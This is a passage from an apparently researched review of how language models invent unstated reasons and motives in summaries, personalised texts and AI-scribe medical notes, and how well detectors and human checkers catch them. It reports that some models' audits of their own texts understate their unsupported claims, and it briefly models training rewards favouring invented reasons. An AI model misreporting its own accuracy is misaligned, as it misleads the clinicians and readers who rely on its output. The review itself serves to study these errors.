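If raters notice one invented reason in ten, the penalty for each one they notice has to be more than ten times the benefit of inventing a reason, or it won't discourage invention. This model is simple, and nobody has measured its quantities, but it shows why a heavy penalty may do little if raters rarely catch inventions.

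*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), the most direct test on summaries, trained models to prefer whichever of two summaries was more consistent according to several automatic measures. The researchers discarded pairs on which the measures disagreed too much. Consistency scores rose, and small older models such as BART caught up with much larger recent ones. Rewards can therefore change how faithful summaries are, but because the experiment rewarded consistency, it doesn't show that the usual rewards make summaries less faithful. The measures may also miss invented motives that sound plausible.

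Other evidence is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on human preferences reduced some kinds of hallucination, such as common misconceptions. But in Kankowski and colleagues' experiments with German sentences, instruction tuning made most models much more likely to add an unrequested explanation. A proper test would train two copies of one summariser on the same sources and reward only one for stating that the source leaves something open.

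### Texts that demand content

Some kinds of writing are hard to produce without inventing something. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested this in *The Personalization Mirage* with a benchmark called MirageBench. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people. One was a software engineer in Seattle who had gone rock climbing and whose cat had knocked over a cup of coffee. The models then wrote six texts for each person, including a letter of recommendation and a description of their home.

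Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, split the texts into 143,616 claims and sorted them into four categories. A grounded claim repeats a fact, and a reasonable one takes a single common-sense step beyond it. A stereotype relies on what people assume about a group, for example that software engineers have modern apartments. A fabricated claim has no basis, for example that the climber is looking for a partner who shares a "passion for adventure". A human annotator judged whether each claim in a sample of 400 was supported, meaning grounded or reasonable, and agreed with the model 95% of the time.

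Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of claims were unsupported. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate and Qwen3-8B the highest. The rate varied more by task:

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Unsupported in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe my home | 15% | 27% | 20% | 38% | 58% |
| Letter of recommendation | 12% | 40% | 8% | 40% | 48% |
| What stresses me most? | 22% | 38% | 9% | 31% | 40% |
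| Weekend itinerary | 26% | 35% | 10% | 29% | 39% |
| Dating profile | 34% | 38% | 5% | 24% | 29% |
| Birthday gift | 40% | 33% | 9% | 18% | 27% |

The paper's abstract gives the highest rate as 59%. Every task used the same facts and the same models, so the experiment isolates the effect of the request, which by itself can double the rate of unsupported claims. All 12 models did worst on the description of the home and next worst on the letter.

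The letter is the best example of pressure from a genre. Such letters have to praise specific achievements, but the three remarks about a job, a hobby and a cat contained none, so the models wrote that the person had mentored junior colleagues or shown exceptional leadership. Only 8% of the claims were stereotypes, which suggests that the models were following the conventions of the letter more than guessing what the person was like. The models also had a prompt to make the letter convincing and a general instruction to be specific.

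The rates are somewhat too high as a measure of how often models invent claims, because the judge also counted claims that were implied by the task. If a user asked for a weekend itinerary, the judge marked "the user is planning a weekend trip" as unsupported unless one of the three facts mentioned travel.

MirageBench tests writing about a user rather than summarising. A model can summarise the notes on Maria's meeting without giving her motive, but it can't write a useful letter of recommendation from three casual remarks. The closest equivalent in summarising would be a template for minutes with the heading "Reason for early departure", which a model may fill with an invented reason, much as it invents details for the letter. The stress question is also relevant because it asks for the cause of a feeling, and two in five claims in the answers were unsupported.

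### Is it the length?

Longer texts have more room for unsupported claims. Using the models' own audits of their texts, Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between the length of an output and its rate of unsupported claims. The judge's counts show a less consistent relationship, if the number of claims stands in for length. The correlation between the number of claims and the unsupported rate is about 0.90 across the six tasks, but about 0.31 across the 12 models. Most of the correlation across models is due to GPT-5.4 nano, which made few claims and had a fairly low rate.

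The tasks that produced long texts had high rates, but models that wrote more weren't much worse than models that wrote less. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers call the most concise model, still had a rate of 45%. The tasks with the longest texts were also the ones where the three facts helped least, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of genre. Doing so would require asking for the same letter in 50 words and in 300.

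### Do models know when they are guessing?

MirageBench suggests that models can often tell a stated fact from a guess. When the researchers asked models to list what they could infer about a person and explain why, the judge found only 1% to 5% of the inferences incorrect. Listing reasonable inferences is easier than writing a letter, so the difference in results between the two tasks doesn't measure the effect of genre alone. But it does suggest that much of the invention comes from what the model has been asked to write.

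The models were less reliable when they audited texts they had already written. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 49% that way. Kimi K2.5 classed 58% of its claims as unsupported, compared with the judge's 43%. Across the 12 models, those that classed fewer of their claims as unsupported tended to have more unsupported claims (rank correlation −0.60). With so few models, this correlation is very uncertain (95% interval −0.90 to 0.06).

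An audit can still help to compare texts by the same model. Given one text from the half with more unsupported claims and one from the half with fewer, the chance that the audit reported a higher rate for the first ranged from 58% for Qwen3-8B to 83% for Qwen3.6 Plus. Random guessing would give 50%.

In a smaller trial, models kept notes on a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125, and it removed almost none. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The trial used only two fictional people, and its prompt told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, so the growth isn't surprising. The risk is that an invented attribute, once saved, becomes part of the source for the next text.

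### Bigger models and longer reasoning

Larger models make fewer unsupported claims in ordinary summaries, as the wide gap between GPT-5 and the small Qwen3-8B in the VeriGray data showed. The difference is much smaller when the request calls for detail. In MirageBench, Qwen3-8B's rate was 49% and GPT-5.5's was 39%, about the same as the 38% for the far smaller GPT-5.4 nano. DeepSeek's larger model did slightly worse than its smaller one. The two tests use different definitions, but they suggest that scale does more to prevent misreading than to stop models from inventing detail when asked for it.

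Training models to reason before they answer hasn't solved the problem either. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that reasoning models wrote more complete and more concise summaries than comparable models without reasoning, but not more faithful ones. The largest Qwen3 model scored 95.3% for faithfulness in its ordinary version and 93.9% in its reasoning version, so its shortfall from 100% was about 30% larger with reasoning.

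Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested eight reasoning strategies and three reasoning models on eight datasets and got more mixed results. Strategies that made a model spell out its reasoning often brought summaries closer to human-written ones but could make them less faithful. Models with built-in reasoning tended to write summaries that were more faithful but less like human-written ones. Giving those models a larger reasoning budget didn't reliably improve the summaries and sometimes made them less consistent with the source.

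Yuan and Zhang warn that reasoning can lead models to over-elaborate. A model that works out what a reader would want to know about Maria's meeting may well notice that her reason for leaving is missing. It could then report the gap or fill it. Neither study categorized errors finely enough to show how often extra reasoning leads to an invented motive.

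## Can invented reasons be detected?

Some invented reasons can be detected. The best detectors catch roughly three-quarters of the unfaithful sentences in summaries of short articles, but no published test seems to measure how often they catch an invented motive. The closest results are for causal errors, which are among the hardest to detect. Human checkers also miss many errors, so the labels used to score the detectors are incomplete.

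### One sentence, four detectors

Suppose a summary contains the sentence "Maria left the meeting to avoid the vote," but the source only records that she left. A good detector should flag only "to avoid the vote" as unsupported.

One type of detector is an entailment classifier, a fairly small model trained on labelled sentence pairs like the ones about photographs. SummaC, a common version, compares each summary sentence with every source sentence, keeps the best score, and averages the results. If $e_{ij}$ is the classifier's score for how well source sentence $j$ supports summary sentence $i$, a summary of $n$ sentences gets

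$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,e_{ij}$$

The best match for the sentence is "Maria left the meeting at 3:10", which supports everything except the motive. The classifier might still give the pair a low score, say 0.3, but if the summary's four other sentences score 0.95 each, the average is 0.82 and the summary looks fine. A low score could also be right by luck. Purpose clauses were associated with the neutral label in the data that Gururangan and colleagues examined, so a classifier trained on such data may give any purpose clause a low score, including "to catch her train" when the source states it.

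A second type of check generates questions from the summary, answers them once from the summary and once from the source, and compares the answers. The question "Why did Maria leave the meeting?" reveals the invented reason because the source has no answer. But the check may miss it if the question is "What did Maria avoid?", which presupposes that she avoided something. A model may then find the vote in the source and answer "the vote", which matches the answer from the summary.

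A third method splits the summary into short claims and has an LLM judge check each one. Kim and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write claims that make sense on their own and keep their time, place and cause where possible. That should produce the claim "Maria left the meeting to avoid the vote", so the judge would have to check the motive. But the judge may accept her leaving ten minutes beforehand as enough evidence for it. Splitting also works less well on presuppositions. "Daniel criticised Maria for dodging the vote" could become a claim about what Daniel criticised, with no separate claim that she dodged anything.

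The fourth method is a debate between copies of a model. Koupaee and colleagues assigned two copies the position that a summary was faithful and two the position that it was unfaithful, regardless of what the model would have concluded by itself. The copies argued for up to three rounds. If they still disagreed, further copies read the arguments and voted. The researchers had noticed that a model told that a summary is unfaithful can often find errors it would otherwise miss.

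In a debate about Maria, one side would point out that the notes give only two times, and the other would reply that people who leave just before a vote usually have a reason. The second argument is weak evidence but can easily be made persuasive. Koupaee and colleagues warn that debaters can talk each other out of a correct view, so they also tried holding three separate debates and pooling the votes.

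### Two ways of keeping score

Plain accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. Kim and colleagues tested their judges on 723 claims, of which 654 were faithful. A judge that accepted every claim would be right 90% of the time and catch nothing. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of item:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faithful items accepted}}{\text{all faithful items}}+\frac{\text{unfaithful items flagged}}{\text{all unfaithful items}}\right)$$

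The judge that accepts everything now scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

F1 looks at one kind of item at a time. For unfaithful items, precision is the share of flagged items that really are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful items that the detector flags. F1 combines them in a way that punishes a low value of either:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

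### Chats: older detectors against prompts

Ferracane and colleagues tested prompts and older detectors on summaries of everyday conversations. In their simplest prompt, they asked an OpenAI model whether the summary was consistent with the conversation. In another approach, they had the model list unsupported passages, then rate the support for each from 1 to 5, and they dropped those rated 5. In the most elaborate approach, they used a separate prompt for each type of error, including one in which they defined circumstantial inference and asked for examples of it.

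| Detector | Balanced accuracy, older summarisers | Balanced accuracy, GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval (questions and answers) | 45% | 40% |
| QuestEval (questions and answers) | 48% | 49% |
| SummaC, two versions (entailment) | 43% and 51% | 50% and 47% |
| One yes-or-no prompt | 72% | 62% |
| One prompt for unsupported passages | 72% | 65% |
| A prompt for each error type | 76% | 70% |

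The prompt scores are for versions that included four worked examples. On the newer summaries, the prompts did better than chance, but none of the older detectors did. All the prompts scored lower on the newer summaries than on the older ones, which fits the finding that newer models make more plausible errors.

Using a separate prompt for each error type clearly improved the detection of circumstantial inferences, the category that would include Maria's motive. A model seems to find such guesses more easily when told to look for them. Finding the exact words is much harder. Even the best version had an F1 of only 33% against the passages that human fact-checkers had marked. It could therefore correctly judge a summary unfaithful but mark the wrong passage.

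### Books, meetings and news

In the study of novels, the best judge was Claude 3 Opus when given the entire book. It reached an F1 of 58.2% on unfaithful claims and 95.5% on faithful ones. Those scores imply that it caught 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 31 faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 77%.

GPT-4 Turbo scored an F1 of 38.6% at detecting unfaithful claims when given the whole book, and about 25% when given only the passages a search had found. It did no better with quotations that human readers had picked out as evidence. This makes sense for invented reasons, because a quotation can show that a book gives a different reason, but confirming that it gives no reason at all requires reading the whole book.

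Kim and colleagues left out the claims that readers labeled partly supported or impossible to verify, because those labels are more subjective. Those claims probably included many of the invented motives, so the 58.2% figure may have little bearing on invented reasons.

The debate study used summaries from MeetingBank and Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model. A single judge had a balanced accuracy of 68.2%. One debate raised this to 75.1%, and pooling the votes from three debates raised it to 78.1%. When the debaters could choose their own starting positions, the score was only 69.1%, the same as asking a single model several times and taking the majority answer. Most of the benefit therefore came from making half of the debaters argue that something was wrong. The method also produced more false alarms, as expected when a model is told to find fault.

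The highest score comes from VeriGray, where GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 83.6% when it could also retrieve web pages and 82.5% when it couldn't. With retrieval, it caught 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and 75% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. A fine-tuned classifier, MiniCheck 7B, scored 60.8%.

The 83.6% figure may be too high. Ding and colleagues excluded sentences that were ambiguous or depended on outside knowledge. When they tested the judges on those sentences separately, the judges recognised few of them and mostly passed the ones that depended on outside knowledge as faithful. The retrieved pages were the ones the annotators had saved while labelling, which makes the search much easier than it would be in practice. Disagreements between the human labels and five models, including GPT-5, also prompted the annotators to take a second look. The annotators made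 the final decision, but the labels may still lean slightly towards GPT-5's judgements.

### Errors that people miss

All of these scores are calculated on the assumption that human labels are correct. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *STORYSUMM*, using 96 model-written summaries of 32 short stories from Reddit. In one story, a man asks a woman to be his valentine, she says yes, and he reflects that "Her heart was mine". He then kills her, cuts out her heart and serves it on a plate. The summary says he dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, which is the usual motive for asking somebody to be a valentine. Annotators who checked the summary sentence by sentence missed the error, although it is obvious once somebody points it out.

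The researchers labelled the summaries in three ways. First, three paid annotators judged each sentence. Their agreement was almost perfect (0.85), and by their labels 63.5% of the summaries were faithful. Next, three of the researchers judged the summaries. They agreed on only 46% before discussing the rest, and they found errors in 19 summaries that the annotators had passed but missed errors in 11 that the annotators had caught. Finally, new annotators judged the summaries with the help of possible errors that GPT-4 suggested. After the researchers combined the three sets of labels and removed mistaken objections, only 37.5% of the summaries counted as faithful.

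High agreement among the first annotators therefore did not mean that they had found the errors, since they may have made the same natural assumptions as they read. The choice of annotators mattered even more. In an early trial, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, called 97% of the summaries faithful.

GPT-4's suggestions helped people find more errors, but also led them to report errors that weren't there. With its help, annotators caught 50 of the 60 unfaithful summaries and wrongly rejected 15 of the 36 faithful ones. In one case, GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling a character named Hope a victim of a curse. The annotators agreed with GPT-4 because the curse was aimed at her father, but Hope says in the story that it had condemned her to this life too.

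No automatic detector reached a balanced accuracy of 70%. The method from the study of novels, which splits summaries into claims, was the best overall. Against the first annotators' labels, it scored 67% and the researchers scored 69%. Against the combined labels, it scored 65% and the researchers scored 86%, though this comparison favours the researchers because the combined labels include every error they found. Incomplete labels can make a detector look as good as an expert because they leave out the errors that only careful people find.

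The detectors also produced very different estimates of how many summaries were faithful. MiniCheck classified 18% of them as faithful, while Mixtral classified 97% as faithful when asked to reason before answering. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which detector produced it.

### Tests for causal errors

Most of these studies report one score for all kinds of error, but *LongNovel*, a 2026 test of hallucination detection, reports results for eight kinds. Its annotation guidelines are lenient about added causes, but its error types include causal hallucination, which covers links between unrelated events, causes swapped with their effects, and false reasons for real outcomes. "Maria left to avoid the vote" would fall under the first or the third.

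To get enough examples of each type of error, the researchers planted some by telling a model to rewrite a human-written summary with a particular kind of mistake. Other errors occurred naturally in summaries by GPT-4o and two smaller models. The judges then had to decide whether each of 600 summaries contained a hallucination. The sources were about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long.

On the longest sources, DeepSeek V4 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 83%, GPT-5.2 had 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 67%. Detection varied far more by type of error than by model. GPT-5.2 found 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. Event-order and causal errors were generally the hardest for models to find, and some of the weaker models found no causal errors.

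For these figures, a judge got credit only if its explanation identified the right error. A judge that rejected a summary for a wrong number but missed the invented cause beside it would get no credit. Anyone who then corrected only the number would leave the invented cause in a summary that appeared to have been checked.

Another approach compares relations instead of sentences. In *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues (2026) reduce each text to triples of subject, verb and object, so "Daniel criticised Maria" becomes (daniel, criticise, maria). They then count how many triples the summary shares with the source and with a human-written reference summary.

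This should help when a summary has the right people but the wrong relation between them. It would probably miss Maria's motive, however, because the published procedure looks for subjects attached to the verb. "Maria left the meeting" yields a triple, but in "to avoid the vote", "avoid" has no subject of its own. The procedure has a special rule for some embedded clauses, but parsers usually put purpose clauses in a different category. If the summary said "Maria avoided the vote", the procedure would extract (maria, avoid, vote) and find no match in the source. It would also find no match for a harmless paraphrase such as "Daniel reprimanded Maria".

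The reference summary causes a further problem. One component of the score, which the researchers call positive hallucination, rises with the number of triples that the generated summary $G$ shares with the reference $R$:

$$PH=\frac{2\,|R\cap G|}{|R|+|G|}$$

A higher $PH$ improves the final score even if the shared triples are missing from the source. The collections Katwe and colleagues used included XSum and a relative of it. Maynez and colleagues had found outside material in 73% of the journalists' sentences they checked in XSum. If a journalist's sentence gives a reason that the article lacks, a model that guesses the same reason scores higher. Katwe and colleagues' statistical tests show that the index can distinguish between summarisation models, but they don't show that it can distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

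### Are planted errors like natural ones?

When researchers plant errors, they know where each one is, so nobody has to find it first. The Valentine's story shows how easily people can fail to do that. But planted errors come from a model that was told to get something wrong. When a model is meant to be accurate, it usually makes an error because the error was a likely thing to write. Natural errors should therefore look more plausible on average, which matters because judges miss plausible errors.

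The *LongNovel* experiments, which trained Qwen3-8B to detect hallucinations, give some indirect evidence. On the shortest sources, training only on summaries that models had written normally raised its balanced accuracy from 56.8% to 57.7%. Adding summaries with planted errors raised it to 77.3%. The researchers conclude that planted errors are good training material. But about half of the hallucinated summaries in the test set (156 of 300) also had planted errors, made with the same kinds of prompt, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the results of those prompts. Separate scores for planted and natural errors would show how much of the improvement carries over to natural errors.

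The human checks on *LongNovel* were also easier than real checking, because the two annotators could compare each hallucinated summary with a clean version. They agreed perfectly about the 23 causal errors in their sample. Most people would notice "to avoid the vote" if they saw it next to the same sentence without those words, but someone who receives a summary of a meeting can compare it only with the source.

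### Do judges and summarisers make the same assumptions?

A judge model trained on much the same text as the summariser may rate the same invented motives as plausible. Some evidence suggests that this happens, but none of it is conclusive.

Different models can make the same mistake. In another of the Reddit stories, the narrator visits a mother's grave, hears her voice shouting insults, and replies, "At least you won't hurt me or Hector anymore." Two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model all summarized the conversation as pleasant or comforting, as a visit to a mother's grave usually is in fiction. A judge model from either company might well accept that summary.

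In the study of novels, GPT-4 Turbo was poor at detecting unfaithful claims in its own summaries. Given the whole book, it had an F1 score on these claims of 44% for Mixtral's summaries, 36% for GPT-3.5's, 23% for GPT-4's and 11% for its own. Claude 3 Opus scored at least 60% on all four sets. There were few unfaithful claims, and Kim and colleagues advise caution about the scores for individual summarisers. Both models scored zero on Claude 3 Opus's summaries because those contained hardly any unfaithful claims.

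Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On *LongNovel*, a majority vote by DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significantly better than DeepSeek alone on long sources. Based on the judges' individual scores, the vote would have reached a balanced accuracy of 84% to 87%, depending on source length, if their errors were independent. It reached 82% to 83%. The shortfall is small and could arise because some summaries are harder than others for every judge, but it suggests that adding judges improves accuracy less than their individual scores would lead one to expect.

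Authors can better check a judge's assumptions because they know what they meant. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah and colleagues had writers assess summaries of their own unpublished stories and found that models' ratings did not correlate well with the writers'.

### What to use a judge for

A judge is most useful for finding the sentences that don't need a second look. In the VeriGray data, Ding and colleagues found that GPT-5 with retrieval labeled over 60% of the sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. A person could then concentrate on the rest, which should include sentences like "Maria left to avoid the vote."

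Using the same judge to approve whole summaries is riskier. If 60 of 1,000 sentences were unfaithful, which is about GPT-5's own rate as a summariser, a judge with the scores above would flag 43 of them, along with about 45 faithful ones. Roughly half of its flags would be wrong, and 17 unfaithful sentences would remain among the 912 it accepted.

Those 17 would not be a random sample of the 60. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong dates and 40% of invented motives, and the summaries start with equal numbers of each. Six invented motives would then remain for every wrong date. The summaries would contain fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be invented motives, which readers are also likely to miss.

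## What happens in medical records?

An invented reason does more damage when people act on it, and clinicians write medical notes for other clinicians to act on. A wrong reason in a patient's file may stay there for years, and doctors who have never met the patient may rely on it.

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It usually works in four steps:

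1. A microphone records the consultation, and speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript.
2. A language model receives the transcript, some instructions and a template. A common template, SOAP, has four headings: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment (what the doctor thinks is wrong) and plan.
3. The model writes a draft under those headings.
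4. The doctor corrects and approves the draft, which then enters the record.

Several parts of a note call for a reason. A medication list often has a space for each drug's indication, which is the condition it is meant to treat. Notes on injuries normally say how the injury happened, and notes on refused or abandoned treatment normally say why. The patient may not have mentioned any of this. These examples are made up:

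| Part of the note | What the patient said | What a model might write | What else fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | she takes propranolol | "Propranolol for anxiety" | she takes it for migraine |
| Cause of an injury | her wrist is bruised, and she fell last week | "Wrist bruised in a fall" | somebody grabbed her wrist |
| Declined treatment | she doesn't want a flu vaccine | "Declined vaccine due to concerns about side effects" | she had one at work |
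| Stopped treatment | she stopped taking ramipril last month, and she has a dry cough | "Stopped ramipril due to dry cough" | she ran out while moving house |

Suppose the patient in the last row is Maria. Ramipril lowers blood pressure and is well known to cause a dry cough, so the model's guess that the two are linked makes medical sense. But Maria mentioned the drug at the start of the consultation and the cough ten minutes later, and nobody connected them. Her doctor skims the draft between appointments, recognises both facts and approves it.

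Six months later, a different doctor wants to treat Maria's blood pressure. After reading the note, the doctor thinks she can't tolerate ramipril and avoids it and every related drug. She still has the cough, and the doctor may put off ordering a chest X-ray because the cause seems to be known. A careful doctor would realise that a cough caused by ramipril should have cleared up by now, but no doctor could tell from the note that the model had added the link.

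### The largest count of errors

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the largest manual check of model-written clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each using a 2023 version of GPT-4 to write 25 notes, mostly from mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The researchers all worked for Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe.

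Of the 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The reviewers rated 84 of those (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The examples below and the reviewers' ratings come from the 2024 preprint by Asgari and colleagues.

| Type | Number | Example | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: information absent from the transcript | 82 (43%) | an urgent referral to the emergency department | major |
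| Negation: denies something relevant that was said | 56 (29%) | "No other significant symptoms", although the patient felt tired and hot | major |
| Contextual: mixes up separate topics | 33 (17%) | a cough and breathlessness that began together, although the cough came first | minor |
| Causality: guesses the cause of a condition | 20 (10%) | chest pain that was "possibly stress related" | major |

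Asgari and colleagues considered negations the most worrying type, because someone who later reads a contradictory note can't tell which statement is right. Causal errors can be serious too. The reviewers rated two of the three in the preprint as major: the stress-related chest pain and a possible lung condition that the note linked to the patient's smoking and surroundings.

The prompts told the model to write these notes in the first person as the physician, so its guesses about causes read as the physician's own. If the model adds that chest pain may be due to stress, it attributes a professional opinion to a doctor who never expressed it. A colleague who reads the note may then look less hard for a heart problem.

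The prompts also gave mixed instructions about reasons. One barred the model from relating causes to medical conditions unless the physician had done so. A later prompt dropped that rule and required an indication for every drug, while still forbidding anything the transcript didn't mention. Major hallucinations fell from four to one with the later prompt, but minor ones rose from five to seven. These numbers are too small to show how either instruction affected invented reasons.

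The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments, and no single scribe had that error rate. One version produced three hallucinations in 25 notes. Another, which extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54, more than a quarter of the total. In one experiment, clinicians wrote the notes, so the total may include some human errors.

The rate is also low partly because it counts sentences rather than notes. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the errors were spread at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The figure from Asgari and colleagues is the lowest in that range, and would have been much higher if it had counted notes.

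### Two smaller studies

*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) classified errors into the same four types at a hospital in Kyoto. A commercial service drafted summaries from patients' records, and the two researchers, both physical therapists, checked 11 of the drafts and found 19 hallucinations. Twelve were contextual, mostly old test results presented as current, and five of those were major. Six were fabrications, five of them major. Only one was causal, and it was minor. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the causal share runs from below 1% to about 26%, which is compatible with the 10% that Asgari and colleagues found.

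*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Specialist trainees found that 42% of the summaries contained hallucinations, 10% contradicted the notes, and 47% were missing information. A third had no errors.

The researchers sorted 48 hallucinations by subject and labeled only one "cause of symptoms". In that case, the summary attributed a headache to the after-effects of surgery, but the note did not. Most of the others were about follow-up appointments and advice, or filled in words that the hospital had removed to protect patients' privacy.

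| | Asgari and colleagues | Nakano and Imura | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | conversations | patient records | one doctor's note per visit |
| Documents checked | 450 | 11 | 100 |
| Hallucinations | 191 | 19 | 48 |
| Hallucinations per document | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Labelled as causal | 20 (10%) | 1 (5%) | 1 (2%) |

### Why do causal errors look so rare?

Some invented causes were classified as other kinds of error. In the emergency study, one summary gave a diagnosis that was "likely due to cyst or surgery", which Williams and colleagues counted as an invented diagnosis. In another case, the hospital had removed some words from a note, and GPT-4 filled the gap with vertigo "likely due to a stroke". The patient had a migraine. Williams and colleagues apparently classified this error as "redacted information", the category for such filled-in words. At least three of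 the 48 hallucinations therefore stated a cause, each under a different label.

The invented stroke was also the most dangerous hallucination in that study. An emergency physician scored each error's potential harm from 0 to 7. The hallucinations averaged 0.42, but the stroke scored 6, for potential severe permanent harm, and no other hallucination scored 4 or more.

The error categories in the study by Asgari and colleagues overlap. Their preprint lists the same sentence, about a cough and breathlessness "possibly exacerbated by smoking", as an example of both fabrication and causality. Another example of fabrication is a plan to continue taking Advil "as needed for pain relief". The plan includes a reason for taking the drug, but the reviewer commented only that the plan was not in the transcript. An invented reason for taking a drug could therefore easily be among the 82 fabrications instead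 of the 20 causal errors.

The preprint's definition of causality is also narrow. It covers guesses about the cause of a medical condition, described as made-up links between two things that the speakers mentioned separately. "Stopped ramipril due to dry cough" links two such things, but it may not qualify because it gives a patient's reason for a decision, not the cause of a condition. "Declined vaccine due to concerns about side effects" fits even less well, because nobody mentioned side effects. None of the three studies has a label for patients' motives.

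Nakano and Imura likewise counted unsupported diagnoses as fabrications, including some that the model had derived from symptoms. A diagnosis often explains the symptoms, so some of these fabrications may have been invented causes. Their template also gave the model little opportunity to invent motives, because none of its nine sections, which included comorbidities, physical function and cognition, covered why a patient had done something.

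The type of source can also affect how many causal errors a model makes. The emergency summaries came from notes that already included a doctor's assessment, so the model could often copy a cause from them. A conversation transcript is less likely to include the cause.

Finally, as with the studies of stories and conversations, nobody counted the opportunities for error, which here are the sentences that state a cause. If one sentence in 20 stated a cause, about 650 of the 12,999 sentences would, and 20 errors among them would be a rate of 3%, twice the overall rate.

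### Psychiatric notes

Feelings and motives matter more in psychiatry than in most of medicine, and psychiatrists' notes are often terse. For *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 63 such notes from a German hospital so that patients could understand them. They told the model to use empathetic language but to include only information and judgements that were explicit in the note. The rewritten notes were 39% longer on average.

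Three psychiatrists compared the versions and counted the errors in 20 of the notes. They found 134 errors, of which 55 (41%) were speculation. Of the 20 notes, 19 contained at least one speculative addition. Another 13 errors exaggerated the emotional content.

One psychiatrist's note recorded a phone call in which the patient "forgot appointment, apologizes". In the model's rewrite, the patient "expressed regret". The note also mentioned that the patient's family doctor was going on holiday, and the model added that this might affect the patient's care. The researchers acknowledge that the psychiatrist may well have had that in mind, but it isn't in the note.

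Here too, some invented reasons were classified under other categories. One psychiatrist had written that a patient "sleeps", adding in brackets that she feels she does but doesn't look at the clock. The model wrote that she feels as if she doesn't sleep, "as she avoids looking at the clock". It reversed her impression and invented a reason for the new one. The researchers counted this as a misread symptom.

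The model could also drop a reason that the original note implied. One note recorded that a patient's aggression and urge to punish themselves had gone, with "no more taking Paracetamol". Psychiatrists understood that the patient had been taking the painkiller, which can damage the liver, as a form of self-harm. The rewritten note put the paracetamol in a separate sentence, so it looked as if the patient had stopped a prescribed medicine for no stated reason. A reader who guessed at the reason could easily get it badly wrong.

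These results overstate the risk from current scribes. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old, and the request for empathy made emotional additions likely. The psychiatrists' agreement on errors (0.64) was also slightly below the usual standard of 0.67. But the prompt banned unstated information, and the model still added it when also asked for a warmer, fuller text.

AI scribes can get a patient's feelings wrong even when they aren't asked for empathy. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026), participants reported that a scribe had described a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't, a word that could suggest mania in a psychiatric record.

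### The Ontario audit

The studies described so far each looked at one or two systems. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers 20 AI scribes that the Canadian province had approved for doctors to buy. During selection, the province's purchasing agency gave every company the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The auditor later reviewed their comments.

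Nine of the 20 systems invented information. Some added treatment steps nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Notes also stated that the patient had anxiety or that there were "no masses found", although the recordings mentioned neither. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

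The two results are compatible, although nine systems out of 20 sounds far worse than 1.47% of sentences. At the rate that Asgari and colleagues found, a system that wrote two notes of average length would have about a 57% chance of at least one hallucination, so we would expect hallucinations from 11 or 12 systems out of 20. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, and the two groups of reviewers may have applied different standards.

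The accuracy of the notes made up only 4% of a company's score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. There was no minimum mark, so a system could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. The companies also produced their notes offline, which would have let them run a recording several times and submit the best result, but they had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes.

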